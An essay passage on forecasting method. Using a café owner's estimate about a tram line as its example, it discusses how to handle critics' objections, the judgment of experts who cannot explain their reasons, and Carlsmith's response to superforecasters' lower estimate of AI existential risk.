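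Other doubts are about whether the estimate answers the right question. Lifland's complaint about Carlsmith's framing, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is an example. It is neither a stage nor a route, and not quite a common factor. Someone could similarly tell the café owner that she needs people walking past her door, and that a new school across the road would be as good as a tram. Her 12% might then be accurate but still be the wrong number for deciding about the lease.

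The steps also handle experts badly. Imagine that a retired transport planner reads the café owner's list and says that lines like this open more often than the list implies, but can't say why. Under step 2 the café owner would dismiss her objection, and under step 6 the planner could justify only the same small correction as the friend. That seems wrong if she has watched thirty tram projects. Her experience makes her opinion evidence, whether or not she names a fallacy. The café owner should ask what probability the planner would give and how her earlier predictions turned out, then weigh the answer like any other forecast.

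Carlsmith was in a similar position when the superforecasters' total came out at 1%, compared with his original 5%. The arguments in their reviews hadn't moved him much, and he wasn't sure how far to defer to bare numbers on a long-term question. But he thought that much of a forecaster's skill may lie in how they weigh considerations everybody already knows about, which is hard to argue about and may be where good forecasters have the biggest advantage. He became somewhat more skeptical of his own view but didn't move heavily towards theirs. That seems a reasonable way to treat people with good records who can't point to the mistake.

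The opposite failure is when a critic passes every step with a made-up explanation. The neighbour named a common factor, gave numbers, changed the estimate a lot, and would easily pass the control and the swap. He may still be wrong about the trams. If lines in other cities fail about as often under friendly councils as under hostile ones, usually because the ground is bad or the builders are expensive, then political support makes little difference, and the café owner's 12% was closer than his 27%.
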